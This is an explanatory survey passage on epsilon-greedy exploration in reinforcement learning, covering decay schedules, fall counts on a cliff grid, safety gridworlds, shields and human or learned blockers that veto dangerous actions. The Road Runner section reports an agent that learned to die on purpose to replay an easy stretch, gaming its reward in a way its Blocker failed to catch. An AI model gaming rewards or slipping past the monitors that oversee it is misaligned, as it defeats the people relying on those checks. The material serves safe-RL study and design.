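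This matters for larger agents because readers can't tell from a description such as "Q-learning" how many steps the target covers. R2D2, for example, uses five-step returns. With a replay buffer, the random actions in those returns come from earlier in training. If ε has since fallen, the targets reflect more exploration than the agent now does, until newer transitions replace the old ones.

### Friend or foe

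Random actions can also help an agent, as in the *friend or foe* grid. The agent chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In one room, a friend predicts the agent's choice and puts the reward in that box. In another, a foe also predicts the choice but puts the reward in the other box. In a third, the reward's position is random.

Against the foe, the agent does best if its choice is unpredictable. An epsilon-greedy agent has trouble with this because it repeats its greedy action on most steps. Rainbow avoided this problem because its greedy action was to walk up into a wall. It stayed there until a random move took it left or right to one of the boxes, so its choice of box was random.

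The trick worked reasonably well early in training, when ε was high. Leike and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps, and the policy did poorly once ε was low. At ε = 0.01, the agent makes a random move to the left or right only once every 200 steps on average. If one such move is enough to reach a box, about 61% of episodes would reach the 100-step limit without one.

A2C performed almost optimally in all three rooms because it could learn to choose each box with a suitable probability. Lowering ε in a room with a foe may therefore remove randomness that the agent's policy depends on. Rainbow's result also shows that Q-learning's behaviour can depend on ε when something else in the environment reacts to the agent.

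### Island navigation

In *island navigation*, a robot has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. The agent also receives its distance from the nearest water, and Leike and colleagues wanted it to keep that distance above zero throughout training.

Rainbow and A2C both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm had a way to use the distance to the water as a safety limit, so both ignored it. Rainbow's exploration schedule made it take a random action on about 455,000 of its million training steps.

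With real robots, training like this would mean more than a hundred broken machines before the agent learned the task.

### What small grids can tell us

None of these grids is larger than 10 by 10 cells, and Leike and colleagues designed each one to bring out a particular problem. The experiments are good evidence that a mechanism exists. The whisky result, for example, shows that a network trained with a one-step Q-learning update can fail to account for a large increase in its own exploration rate. But it provides little evidence about how often a robot or a commercial system would face such a choice, or how much harm would follow.

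Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. Discarding them makes average learning curves easier to compare, but the worst runs may be the most important for safety.

Small grids can also make an agent look worse than it would in a larger task. Rainbow needed considerable tuning to earn high rewards on them, partly because single random moves explore a grid inefficiently. Other problems may appear only in larger environments, where an agent meets many new states and has to rely more on their similarity to familiar ones.

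Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in these simple grids is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated setting, but that passing the tests does not prove it is safe. An agent that avoids the whisky has learned to allow for one visible change in its exploration rate. It could still forget a rare disaster or walk into lava when the bridge moves.

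## How exploration schedules are chosen

An *exploration schedule* is a rule for changing ε over training. It affects how many accidents the agent has and when they happen, and for a Sarsa agent, it also affects which path the agent learns. In the island grid, Rainbow took random actions on nearly half of its training steps because its designers started ε at 1 and lowered it over most of the run. Lowering ε faster would have meant fewer random steps near the water, but also fewer chances to find the goal.

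### Five common formulas

Here t counts steps or episodes since training began, starting from 1, and n(s) counts the agent's visits to state s, including the current one.

| Schedule | Exploration rate | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | The rate |
| Linear | the larger of ε_end and ε_start − (ε_start − ε_end) × t/T | Start, floor and length T |
| Exponential | the larger of ε_end and ε_start × β^t | Start, floor and decay factor β |
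| 1/t | the smaller of ε_start and c/t | Start and scale c |
| Visit count | c/n(s) | Scale c |

A constant exploration rate keeps causing accidents after the agent has finished learning. It makes sense when the environment keeps changing, because the agent then has to keep learning. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a constant rate of 0.2 in one of its agents so that the agent can escape outdated loops. On the cliff edge, that rate would cause a fall in 43% of attempts.

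With a linear schedule, the designer has to choose T, the number of steps over which epsilon falls, by guessing how long the agent needs to explore. If T is too short, the agent stops exploring before it has found the goal. If T is a fixed share of the training run, as it often is, doubling the length of the run also doubles the number of random actions and the accidents they cause.

Small changes in β greatly change how fast an exponential schedule decays. The exploration rate halves every 69 counts at β = 0.99, every 693 at 0.999 and every 6,931 at 0.9999. Without a floor on the rate, the agent makes only a limited number of random draws, however long it trains. If the rate starts at 1 and decays at β = 0.999 per step, the agent makes about 1,000 random draws in total, which is fewer than seven on average for each of the 148 action values on the cliff grid.

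The 1/t schedule falls quickly at first and then very slowly. If t counts steps and ε = 1/t, the agent makes only about 14 random draws in its first million steps, most of them before it has learned anything. If t counts episodes, the agent makes many more random draws, so a published schedule is of little use without the unit of t.

A visit-count schedule avoids this problem by lowering epsilon separately for each state as the agent visits it more often. The agent explores most in states it has rarely visited, which is useful for learning but risky if one of those states is dangerous. The method also needs a count of visits to each state. A neural-network agent that sees camera images may never meet exactly the same state twice, so its designer has to decide which states to count together.

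### Rates that follow the prediction error

A schedule can also respond to how wrong the agent's estimates are. One such rule keeps a separate rate for each state and updates it after every action there:

ε(s) ← (1 − w) × ε(s) + w × (1 − e^(−x))/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = α × |target − Q(s, a)|/σ

The prediction error is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and α is the step size. The designer sets w, the weight of the newest error, and σ, the size of error that counts as large. As the estimates improve, x shrinks towards zero and the rate falls with it.

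Near a cliff, this rule can do the opposite of what the designer wants. Suppose an agent at ε = 0.1 falls for the first time, with a value estimate of 0 and a target of −100. With α = 0.1, σ = 10 and w = 0.25, its exploration rate in that cell rises from 0.1 to about 0.19. The fall therefore makes the agent almost twice as likely to take the same deadly action at random on its next visit.

The exploration rate can also settle at the wrong level. If the environment is random, the errors in the agent's estimates never disappear and it keeps exploring. If every reward is zero until the agent reaches a distant goal, estimates of zero look accurate, and the agent stops exploring before it finds the goal.

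### Several agents with different rates

When many copies of an agent collect experience in parallel, the designer can give each copy its own fixed rate. For copies numbered i = 0 to N − 1, one formula is:

ε_i = ε_max^(1 + a × i/(N − 1))

The designer sets the highest exploration rate, ε_max, and the spread, a. With eight copies of the agent, ε_max = 0.4 and a = 7, the rates are 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on down to 0.0007. The learner always receives experience from both exploratory and nearly greedy copies, so the designer doesn't have to choose when to stop exploring.

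Accidents are spread very unevenly across the copies. The copy at 0.4 makes 60% of all the random draws, so if the copies are physical robots, that one will probably break first. Sarsa is on-policy, so a Sarsa learner trained on the combined experience of all eight copies learns values for a mixture of exploration rates that no single copy follows. The path it learns may be too cautious for the copy at 0.0007 and too risky for the one at 0.4.

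### How fast should the rate fall?

The theory is clearest for *bandits*, problems with a single state and several actions, like the two buttons. The usual measure is *regret*, the expected reward the agent has lost by not always choosing the best action. With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to time, because the agent keeps choosing worse actions at the same rate.

Earlier work by Lai and Robbins had shown that regret must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of choices. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that epsilon-greedy can achieve this kind of growth if ε falls as 1/t. For K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, their rate on the nth choice is:

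ε_n = the smaller of 1 and cK/(d²n)

Here d must be no larger than the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions. If c is above 5, the chance of choosing any particular worse action on the nth choice is at most about c/(d²n). Adding these chances over time shows that total regret grows logarithmically with the number of choices.

One of the paper's test problems has two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. With d = 0.1 and c = 5, which are at the edge of the range the proof covers, the agent acts entirely at random for its first 1,000 choices. Counting only the losses from random draws, it loses about 280 points over 100,000 choices and 395 over a million. An agent with epsilon fixed at 0.1 loses 500 and 5,000 over the same numbers of choices.

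To set d, the designer needs to know roughly how much better the best action is before the agent has tried it. Auer and colleagues set d to the true gap in their experiments and searched for a good c on each problem. With this tuning, epsilon-greedy was almost always the best of the methods they compared, averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 choices each. But no value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance usually dropped quickly when c was wrong. If c was too small, regret grew linearly, and if it was too large, the agent explored far more than it needed to. Even the tuned version did less well on two problems with ten actions, because it explored all the worse actions equally.

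The formula produces a much worse schedule when one action is disastrous. Suppose a bandit has three actions worth −100, 1 and 2. The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling them shrinks the gap between the two good actions to 1/102. With c = 5, the schedule then includes about 156,000 purely random choices, a third of which would be disasters. The agent could rule out the −100 action after a few tries, but this schedule makes it keep taking that action while it learns which of the other two is better.

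### Trying every action forever

In problems with many states, Sarsa needs a schedule that is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) to reach optimal values and behaviour. Singh and colleagues proved that the schedule epsilon = c/n(s) is GLIE if c is between 0 and 1, where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s.

Their proof uses the fact that if the probabilities of choosing an action on successive visits to a state add up to infinity, the agent chooses that action infinitely often. An exploration rate of c/n(s) meets this condition because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and the rate still shrinks to zero. The other formulas compare as follows.

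| Schedule | Keeps trying every action | Becomes greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No |
| Linear or exponential, with a floor | Yes | No |
| Linear or exponential, down to zero | No | Yes |
| 1/t with one clock for all states | Not always | Yes |
| c/n(s) or 1/√n(s) | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the exploration rate by the same time count in every state fails in states the agent reaches only by several random moves in a row. From the top row of the cliff grid, an agent needs two random downward moves to reach an edge cell, and the chance of this at time t is about 1/(16t²) in each column. Over an infinite run, this adds up to about 0.1 expected visits per edge cell, so many edge cells would never be visited again. If each state has its own visit count, the exploration rate in a rarely visited cell stays high until the agent returns.

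"Every action" includes stepping off the cliff. With c = 0.9, an agent that has learned the right values falls from a dangerous cell about 2.2 times in 10,000 visits and about 3.2 times in a million, so falls become very rare but never stop. The slower schedule 1/√n(s), which *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* used on the cliff, also satisfies GLIE but causes about 50 falls from the same cell in 10,000 visits.

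If a fall is fatal, GLIE and survival are incompatible. An agent that keeps returning to a dangerous state has a chance of surviving forever only if its exploration rates there have a finite sum, but trying every action infinitely often requires an infinite sum. For example, an agent that starts at ε = 0.01 and multiplies the rate by 0.9 after each edge crossing has about a 76% chance of never falling, but it makes only about one random draw in its lifetime.

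A falling rate is also no safer than a constant one if it starts high. Under c/n(s) with c = 0.9, an agent has about a two-in-a-million chance of surviving 100 edge crossings, compared with about 6% at a constant rate of 0.01. The risk is greatest on the first few visits, when the rate is highest.

### When random exploration is enough

GLIE guarantees that the agent eventually learns the right values, but not how quickly. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the agent has four moves to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of 13 moves leads to a reward, it has to find one sequence in about 67 million.

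Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, studied which problems avoid this and found that it depends on whether the agent can find a better policy close to the one it already follows. If an improvement requires B specific non-greedy actions, the agent takes all of them in one episode with a probability of about (ε/A)^B, where A is the number of actions available. At ε = 0.1 with four actions, each additional non-greedy action required makes the chance 40 times smaller, as does each extra slip near the cliff.

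They illustrate this with three versions of a grid where the shortest route takes 13 steps:

- If the only reward is at the goal, epsilon-greedy needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the route.
- If there are small rewards every B steps along the route, like breadcrumbs, the agent only has to find the next one. The difficulty then depends on B instead of the full length.
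- If the breadcrumbs lead to a corner away from the goal, the agent learns to follow them and gets stuck. It then needs exponentially many episodes to discover the larger reward.

Dann and colleagues also derive how ε should depend on the number of training episodes, T. Exploring reduces total reward by at most εHT over the run, where H is the number of steps per episode, while exploring too little delays learning. With helpful breadcrumbs, the best compromise is to make ε proportional to T^(−1/(B + 1)). If B = 2, the best ε halves when the run is eight times as long. If B = 5, the run has to be 64 times as long for the same reduction, because the agent needs more exploration to find the next reward.

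These results use an exploration rate that stays fixed within each run, and Dann and colleagues leave decreasing rates to future work. They also scale rewards so that each episode's total lies between 0 and 1, which means the analysis has no separate limit on disasters.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) provide better evidence on how often real benchmarks are favourable. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, they built complete tables of states and rewards for 155 problems without randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the generated games of Procgen and 33 small grids. They calculated the action values of an agent that always moves at random, and found that choosing greedily by those values was optimal in 104 of the problems.

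PPO, a common method that learns a policy directly, succeeded more often in problems with this property. It found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51. Laidlaw and colleagues generalise the property into the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps an agent has to plan ahead before it can judge the rest by random play. When that number is small, random exploration can work even in a long task. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to problems with randomness, using an algorithm that alternates between purely random exploration and training on the results.

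In the cliff grid, the optimal route runs along the edge, but an agent that moves at random is very likely to fall from any edge cell, so the values it learns favour moving away from the edge. The video game benchmark results also measure only how much experience an agent needs, not how much harm it does while learning. Purely random exploration may be an efficient way to learn a video game, but it is close to the worst way to learn beside a real cliff because the agent would fall so often.

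### Total falls under each schedule

The edge route has eleven exposed steps, each with an ε/4 chance of a fall, so the agent falls about 2.75ε times per episode. The total number of falls over 10,000 episodes therefore depends on the sum of the exploration rates across those episodes. In this table, t is the episode number.

| Schedule | Falls in 10,000 episodes | Falls in the last 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
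| Constant 0.1 | 2,750 | 275 |
| Exponential, 0.999^t | 2,750 | 0.2 |
| Linear, 1.0 to 0.01 over 1,000 episodes, then held | about 1,600 | 28 |
| 1/t | 27 | 0.3 |
| 1/t, but never above 0.1 | 22 | 0.3 |

The constant and exponential schedules cause the same number of falls at very different times. The timing hardly matters in a simulator where only the final policy counts. If the designer can supervise the machine closely for the first few weeks, the exponential schedule is clearly better because its falls come earlier.

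The formula underestimates falls when ε is high because it leaves out the agent's repeated attempts after each fall. At ε = 0.5, it gives 1.4 falls per episode, while counting repeated attempts gives 3.3. At ε = 1, it gives 2.75, but an agent moving at random falls about 600 times before it first reaches the goal, if nothing ends the episode sooner. The 1/t schedule starts at ε = 1, so its first episode alone could cause more than twenty times as many falls as the table shows for that schedule.

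The total for the linear schedule is also far too low. It rises from about 1,600 to about 6,000 when repeated attempts are counted, and that still leaves out detours. Capping the 1/t schedule at 0.1 barely changes its total in the table but avoids the very damaging first episodes. Starting epsilon at 1 is common in published work, where falls do no damage, but designers should not copy it where falls do.

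Falls caused by wrong estimates come on top of these totals, and a schedule with little exploration may prolong them.

### What a falling rate teaches Sarsa

A Sarsa agent that starts at ε = 1 first learns values for random behaviour. It assigns very low values to all the states near the cliff, so its greedy actions keep it well away from them. As ε falls, walking along the edge becomes less dangerous, and the agent has to revise these values upwards. The best route is along the middle row at ε = 0.1 and along the edge when ε is below about 0.008.

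The floor therefore affects the final path. A Sarsa agent with a floor of 0.01 should stay in the middle row, while one with a floor of 0.005 should eventually return to the edge. Whether it actually does depends on how long it trains at low ε. If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, it is below 0.008 only for the last eight.

Even a much longer period may not be enough. If ε = 1/t, where t is the episode number, the exploration rate falls to 0.8% at episode 125. From then until episode 10,000, an agent following the middle row slips down to the edge only about eleven times, roughly once per edge cell. On most of those visits it climbs straight back, so it learns almost nothing about the value of continuing along the edge. The convergence theorem still applies to versions of this schedule that meet its conditions, but the agent could need far more than 10,000 episodes to follow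 the path the theorem predicts.

Q-learning's values do not depend on ε, so it does not have to revise them in this way. As ε decreases, the agent falls less often, but its greedy path stays the same.

### Schedules in published work

In DQN's 2015 Atari agent, ε started at 1, fell linearly to 0.1 over the first million frames of training, and stayed there. In testing, ε was 0.05. Later DQN variants often used a lower minimum ε. For instance, the Double DQN baseline in Shani and colleagues' Atari experiments used 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing.

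According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQN still usually starts with a high ε, decreases it during training, and then uses a small ε or none at all for evaluation. The paper also warns that other evaluation settings change Atari scores, including episode length and "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. These repeats add randomness that the agent's ε does not control.

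*NFQ2.0* lowers epsilon linearly from 0.8 to 0.05 over the first quarter of the training episodes, because this schedule worked reliably in many setups, even when the other settings were far from ideal. Agents with shaped rewards could manage with less randomness.

Direct comparisons of schedules give less guidance than they seem to. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, tried five kinds of schedule on Cart-Pole, where an episode can earn up to 500 points:

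- The exponential schedule, β^t, earned the most with β = 0.9999. Larger values left the agent acting at random for too long, and with smaller ones it got stuck on a poor policy.
- The linear schedule, which fell from 1 to 0 over 25,000 counts, and a logarithmic one, 1 − log(t + 1)/10, earned less than the two below.
- An inverse schedule had the highest average reward, reaching nearly 300 points.
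- A schedule that combined exponential decay with a sine wave, so that ε kept rising and falling, also beat the linear and logarithmic ones.

Perkins and colleagues suggest that reducing exploration rapidly works better, but they also report that results for every schedule varied substantially from run to run. When they changed the replay buffer to favour transitions with large errors, the inverse schedule, which had been the best, performed very poorly. Their conclusion that the best schedule depends on the task is safer than any ranking of the five schedules.

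*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) compares linear schedules that differ only in length. A DQN agent chose transmission power for three or five users, so it had 64 or 1,024 possible actions. It trained for 500 episodes, and ε fell from 1 to 0.05. The table shows the average reward over the last 30 episodes, with standard deviations between seeds.

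| Share of training before ε reached 0.05 | 64 actions | 1,024 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 195.1 ± 19.1 | 303.5 ± 54.0 |
| 98% | 195.8 ± 18.3 | 278.3 ± 62.0 |
| 95% | 195.2 ± 19.6 | 287.3 ± 58.8 |
| 90% | 196.2 ± 18.5 | 293.6 ± 61.6 |

With 64 actions, the schedule made no detectable difference (p = 0.96). With 1,024, the difference was significant (p = 0.002), and Iradukunda and colleagues conclude that agents with more actions benefit from exploring longer. This is plausible, but the table is only weak evidence for it. The slowest schedule did best, but the second slowest did worst, and the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds.

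The p-value also looks too low for this much variation. The table reports five seeds per setting, while the text says ten, and such a low p-value would be unlikely with either. The test may have treated episodes from the same run as independent. All four schedules are similar anyway, with average exploration rates between 0.48 and 0.52. A comparison with a schedule that ended after 10% of training would have been more informative.

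Other choices mattered much more in that study. With 1,024 actions, the basic DQN agent transmitted 3.7 bits per use of the channel. Two standard improvements to DQN raised this to 4.5, and a simpler learner that treated the task as a bandit problem reached 6.7. The channel changed at random regardless of the agent's actions, so estimating the value of the next state didn't help.

*ICR-RL* (2025) tested a method that predicts action values by comparison with stored episodes. It stores an episode only if its total reward is high enough, so the agent must first find good episodes by chance while exploring. A decay factor of 0.99 was the most stable of four values between 0.8 and 0.999, and a starting exploration rate of 0.7 was the best of four between 0.5 and 0.95. Both were below the highest value tested, so exploring more did not always help.

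None of these comparisons measured disasters separately from reward. They can help a designer find a schedule that learns quickly, but the schedule that earns the most reward in a simulator may cause thousands of accidents during training.

### Choosing a schedule when disasters are possible

If a disaster would be irreversible, the designer should first try to avoid having the agent learn by random actions in the real environment, either by training it in a simulator or by restricting what it may do in dangerous states. Otherwise, a practical starting point for choosing the schedule is the number of disasters that training is allowed to cause.

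Suppose the limit on the cliff grid is 100 falls in 10,000 episodes. The designer sets aside 30 for falls caused by wrong estimates, which leaves 70 for random actions. Random actions cause 2.75ε falls per episode, so the exploration rates ε can add up to about 25 over the 10,000 episodes. A schedule that lowers ε linearly from 0.1 to 0.001 over the first 300 episodes and then holds it there just fits within this total. The calculation assumes that the agent follows the edge, so an agent that learns to keep away will fall less often.

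The starting exploration rate should be the lowest at which the agent reliably finds the goal. The designer can look for it in a simulator by beginning at 0.05 or 0.1 and raising the rate only if the agent fails to learn. Optimistic initial value estimates reduce the need for random actions, as on the standard cliff grid, but they also make the agent try each dangerous action at least once.

The decay of ε should be slow enough for the agent to find the good routes before exploration becomes rare. It helps to compare two or three very different decay lengths, such as 5%, 20% and 50% of training, with at least ten seeds each. If the greedy policy is still improving when ε reaches its floor, the decay was probably too fast. If the policy stopped improving long before then, the extra exploration only caused accidents.

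Even a small floor matters in a long run. On the edge route, a floor of 0.01 would cause about 275 falls in 10,000 episodes, which alone would exceed the limit. The floor can be zero if the agent no longer needs to learn. If the environment may change, the agent needs to keep exploring, preferably away from dangerous states. For a neural network, the designer also has to keep past disasters in the training data, since the agent may forget them as they become rare.

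The **evaluation rate** should match the exploration rate the agent will have in use. For an agent that stops exploring after training, that is ε = 0 with the network's weights frozen. For one that keeps learning, it is the floor value of ε. Evaluation also needs enough episodes to detect rare falls, since an agent that crosses 300 times without falling could still have a fall rate of up to about 1% per crossing, at 95% confidence.

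During training, the designer should record:

- the exploration rate at every step, and whether t counts steps or episodes
- whether each action came from a random draw or from the greedy choice
- every visit to a known dangerous state, and every disaster
- the return with exploration on, alongside regular greedy tests
- the number of disasters for each seed, including the worst one

The record of how each action was chosen is especially useful after an accident. If most falls come from random draws, their number should be close to the sum of εm/k over visits to dangerous states, and lowering ε will reduce them. If most falls come from greedy choices, the agent's estimates are wrong, and lowering ε may delay their correction.

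## Making random actions less dangerous

An agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad, so an agent that starts with no knowledge of the cliff has to fall off it to find out where it is. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid harm completely without knowledge from outside its own experience.

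Outside knowledge can come from a map of the hazards, a supervisor, recordings of someone doing the task safely, or a simulator. Any of these can make exploration safer, but they fail where the knowledge is wrong or missing.

### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide the methods into two groups. Risk-sensitive methods change the objective, so the agent learns to maximise something other than its average return. Safe exploration methods keep the objective and change which actions the agent tries while it learns.

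A risk-sensitive objective can leave the danger of random actions untouched. Heger's worst-case version of Q-learning, from 1994, keeps the lowest value it has calculated for each action:

Q̂(s, a) ← the smaller of Q̂(s, a) and r + γ × (the highest Q̂(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

On the standard cliff grid, a given move from a given square always has the same result, so its worst result is its only result. An agent with this rule therefore learns the same values as a Q-learning agent and falls off the edge just as often, because the rule accounts for randomness in the environment but not for the agent's own random moves.

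The rule is too cautious on the slippery grid. In the worst case, the agent never leaves S, so without discounting its values fall without limit. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a cliff world with random outcomes and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

Other risk-sensitive objectives penalise the variance of the return, which can be a poor measure of danger. If a fall ended the episode, an agent that always jumped off the cliff on its first move would have zero variance. A more direct objective subtracts a multiple of the probability of ending in a disaster. García and Fernández point out that the agent has to run into disasters repeatedly to learn that probability, so this objective doesn't protect it during training either.

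### A lower exploration rate near known hazards

A designer who has a map of the hazards can lower ε in the dangerous states only. Suppose ε is 1% in the eleven dangerous states of the cliff grid and 30% everywhere else. A random action moves an agent in the middle row down to the edge on 7.5% of its steps, but its chance of falling on the next step is 0.25%. The risk is about one in 5,300 per cell, compared with one in 1,600 at a uniform 10%, even though the agent explores three times as much in the safe cells.

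The risk never reaches zero. An agent that follows the edge still falls in 2.7% of its attempts, and it learns slowly about the cells where it rarely explores. Lower exploration rates near the danger helped in Shani and colleagues' T-shaped maze, where the agent had to get past the cliff to reach its goal.

Without a map of the dangerous states, the agent can estimate the risk itself. García and Fernández describe methods that use a risk measure, such as one based on prediction errors, to set the probability of each exploratory action. But an agent that estimates risk only from experience can't anticipate its first accident.

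### Taking the deadly move out of the draw

If the map also shows which move goes over the edge, the designer can remove that move from the random draw. In the ten cells above the cliff, the agent then draws from "up", "left" and "right", and at S it draws from every move except "right". At ε = 0.1, the greedy move has a 93.3% chance of being chosen and each of the other two has a 3.3% chance. As long as the greedy move is safe, the chance of falling on the edge route drops from 24% per attempt to zero, and the agent still draws at random on a tenth of its steps.

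An error in the map restores the risk. If the map leaves out one cliff cell, the agent again has a 2.5% chance of randomly choosing "down" each time it acts from the cell above. A Q-learning agent that keeps to the edge route then has a 92% chance of falling there at least once in 100 crossings.

Shifting the whole map one column to the right leaves two deadly moves in the random draw, "right" at S and "down" in the first edge cell. It also marks the goal as cliff, which does little harm while the restriction applies only to random draws. If the restriction applied to greedy choices too, the agent could never reach the goal.

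Restricting the draw does not prevent the falls that come from greedy choices while the agent's estimates are still wrong.

### How a shield works

A shield checks every action, greedy or random, before the agent carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

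Their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment may respond in any way the model allows. It blocks an action if the environment could then force a violation, however carefully the agent acted afterwards. The shield can therefore act early, which matters when a car is heading for a cliff, because a rule that blocked only the last metre would act too late for the car to stop.

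One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second and there may be no outflow. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. With replacement, the agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

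Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grids with epsilon-greedy Q-learning. Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster, partly because they could update several action values after one blocked move. In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about surfacing and did not change the score.

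These results don't show how well a shield works with inaccurate information about its environment, because the models of both grids were exact and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is part of newer work in which the shield's model is learned. The designer then needs to know less at the start, but the data for the model has to come from a safe source.

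### What a shielded agent fails to learn

On the cliff grid, a shield changes the path that Sarsa learns. Without one, the best route at ε = 0.1 is the middle row, with a return of about −20.7. If a shield limits the agent to safe moves, random actions on the edge cause only detours, and the edge route becomes the best at about −15. A shielded Sarsa agent therefore learns to walk along the edge, where it depends on the shield most. If the shield's map has an error, the agent no longer has a spare row between it and the cliff.

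Removing the shield after training can send the agent off the cliff. The agent has never tried the blocked moves, so its estimates for them are still zero, while its estimates for the safe moves are all negative. At S, the greedy action is therefore "right", into the cliff. If the agent is still learning, it will fall at least once from each of the eleven dangerous states as it follows its old route. If learning has stopped and ε = 0, it will step off at S on every attempt and never reach the goal.

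A shield that replaces actions can teach the agent more, depending on how the agent records a blocked move. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options:

- The agent gives the blocked move the reward of the safe one that replaced it. If the shield turns "down" into "right", the two moves end up with the same value, and the agent never learns to avoid "down".
- The agent gives the blocked move a penalty. It then learns that "down" is bad without falling. On the cliff grid at ε = 0.1, a penalty above about 8 points is also enough to make Sarsa prefer the middle row.

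Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield has to stay on after training whether or not the agent was penalized for choosing unsafe actions, because penalties don't guarantee a safe final policy. Penalties can also reduce performance. On their larger grid, the only agent that found the best path received no penalties and submitted three actions at a time to the shield.

### A person who blocks actions

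When nobody can write down a complete safety rule, a person can watch the agent and block its dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. For about the first four hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and penalized the agent for each attempt. A neural network called the *Blocker* then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

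Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe for each game, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game. When a person and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Space Invaders agent started with an exploration rate of 1, so blocking worked even when all its actions were random.

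In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, blocking cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker did much worse. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy part of the game, and after 16 million frames it learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it, which the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

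The Pong experiment also showed that the Blocker has to stay on, because the agent was still attempting catastrophic actions long after it had mastered the game.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from its learned probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, from its learned probabilities | No | 0.003 |
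| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the network was still learning, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the danger. Intrinsic fear is meant to break this cycle of forgetting.

Supervision is expensive because the person has to watch all the safe frames too. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

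In Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The agent attempted catastrophes often at first, so the Blocker soon had enough examples. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from an agent this careful would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

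The method also works only if a last-moment correction can prevent the disaster, as when an agent is about to step off the cliff in the cliff grid. It would not help a car already going too fast to stop.

More recent robot-learning systems use a person's corrections both for protection and as training data. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the person usually still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in, and supply the correction. In the paper's approach, a second learning agent decides when to step in and supplies the correction, and the person remains as a backup.

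### Recovery policies

Much of the work from 2026 gives the agent two policies, a task policy and a recovery policy for getting out of danger. A learned estimate of danger determines which one acts. In *SEVI* (2026), the recovery policy takes over if the proposed action looks too risky or the system has too little data to judge it. The designer sets both thresholds using recorded data. *RECREG* (2026) trains the two policies at the same time and assumes the agent starts in states from which the recovery policy is safe.

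Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, report some of the best measured results, including a test on a real machine. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, the agent checks whether:

cost so far + γ^t × (estimated cost of taking this action and then acting cautiously) < d

Here t is the step number and d is the *safety budget*, the total cost allowed per episode. If the condition fails, the cautious policy acts instead. The cost estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain.

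On the cliff grid, each fall could have a cost of 1, and the cautious policy could be one that follows the top row. Moving right along the edge would pass the check if the model was accurate there, because the cautious policy could still climb back up. Moving down would fail. The agent can therefore explore the edge, which the cautious policy would never do.

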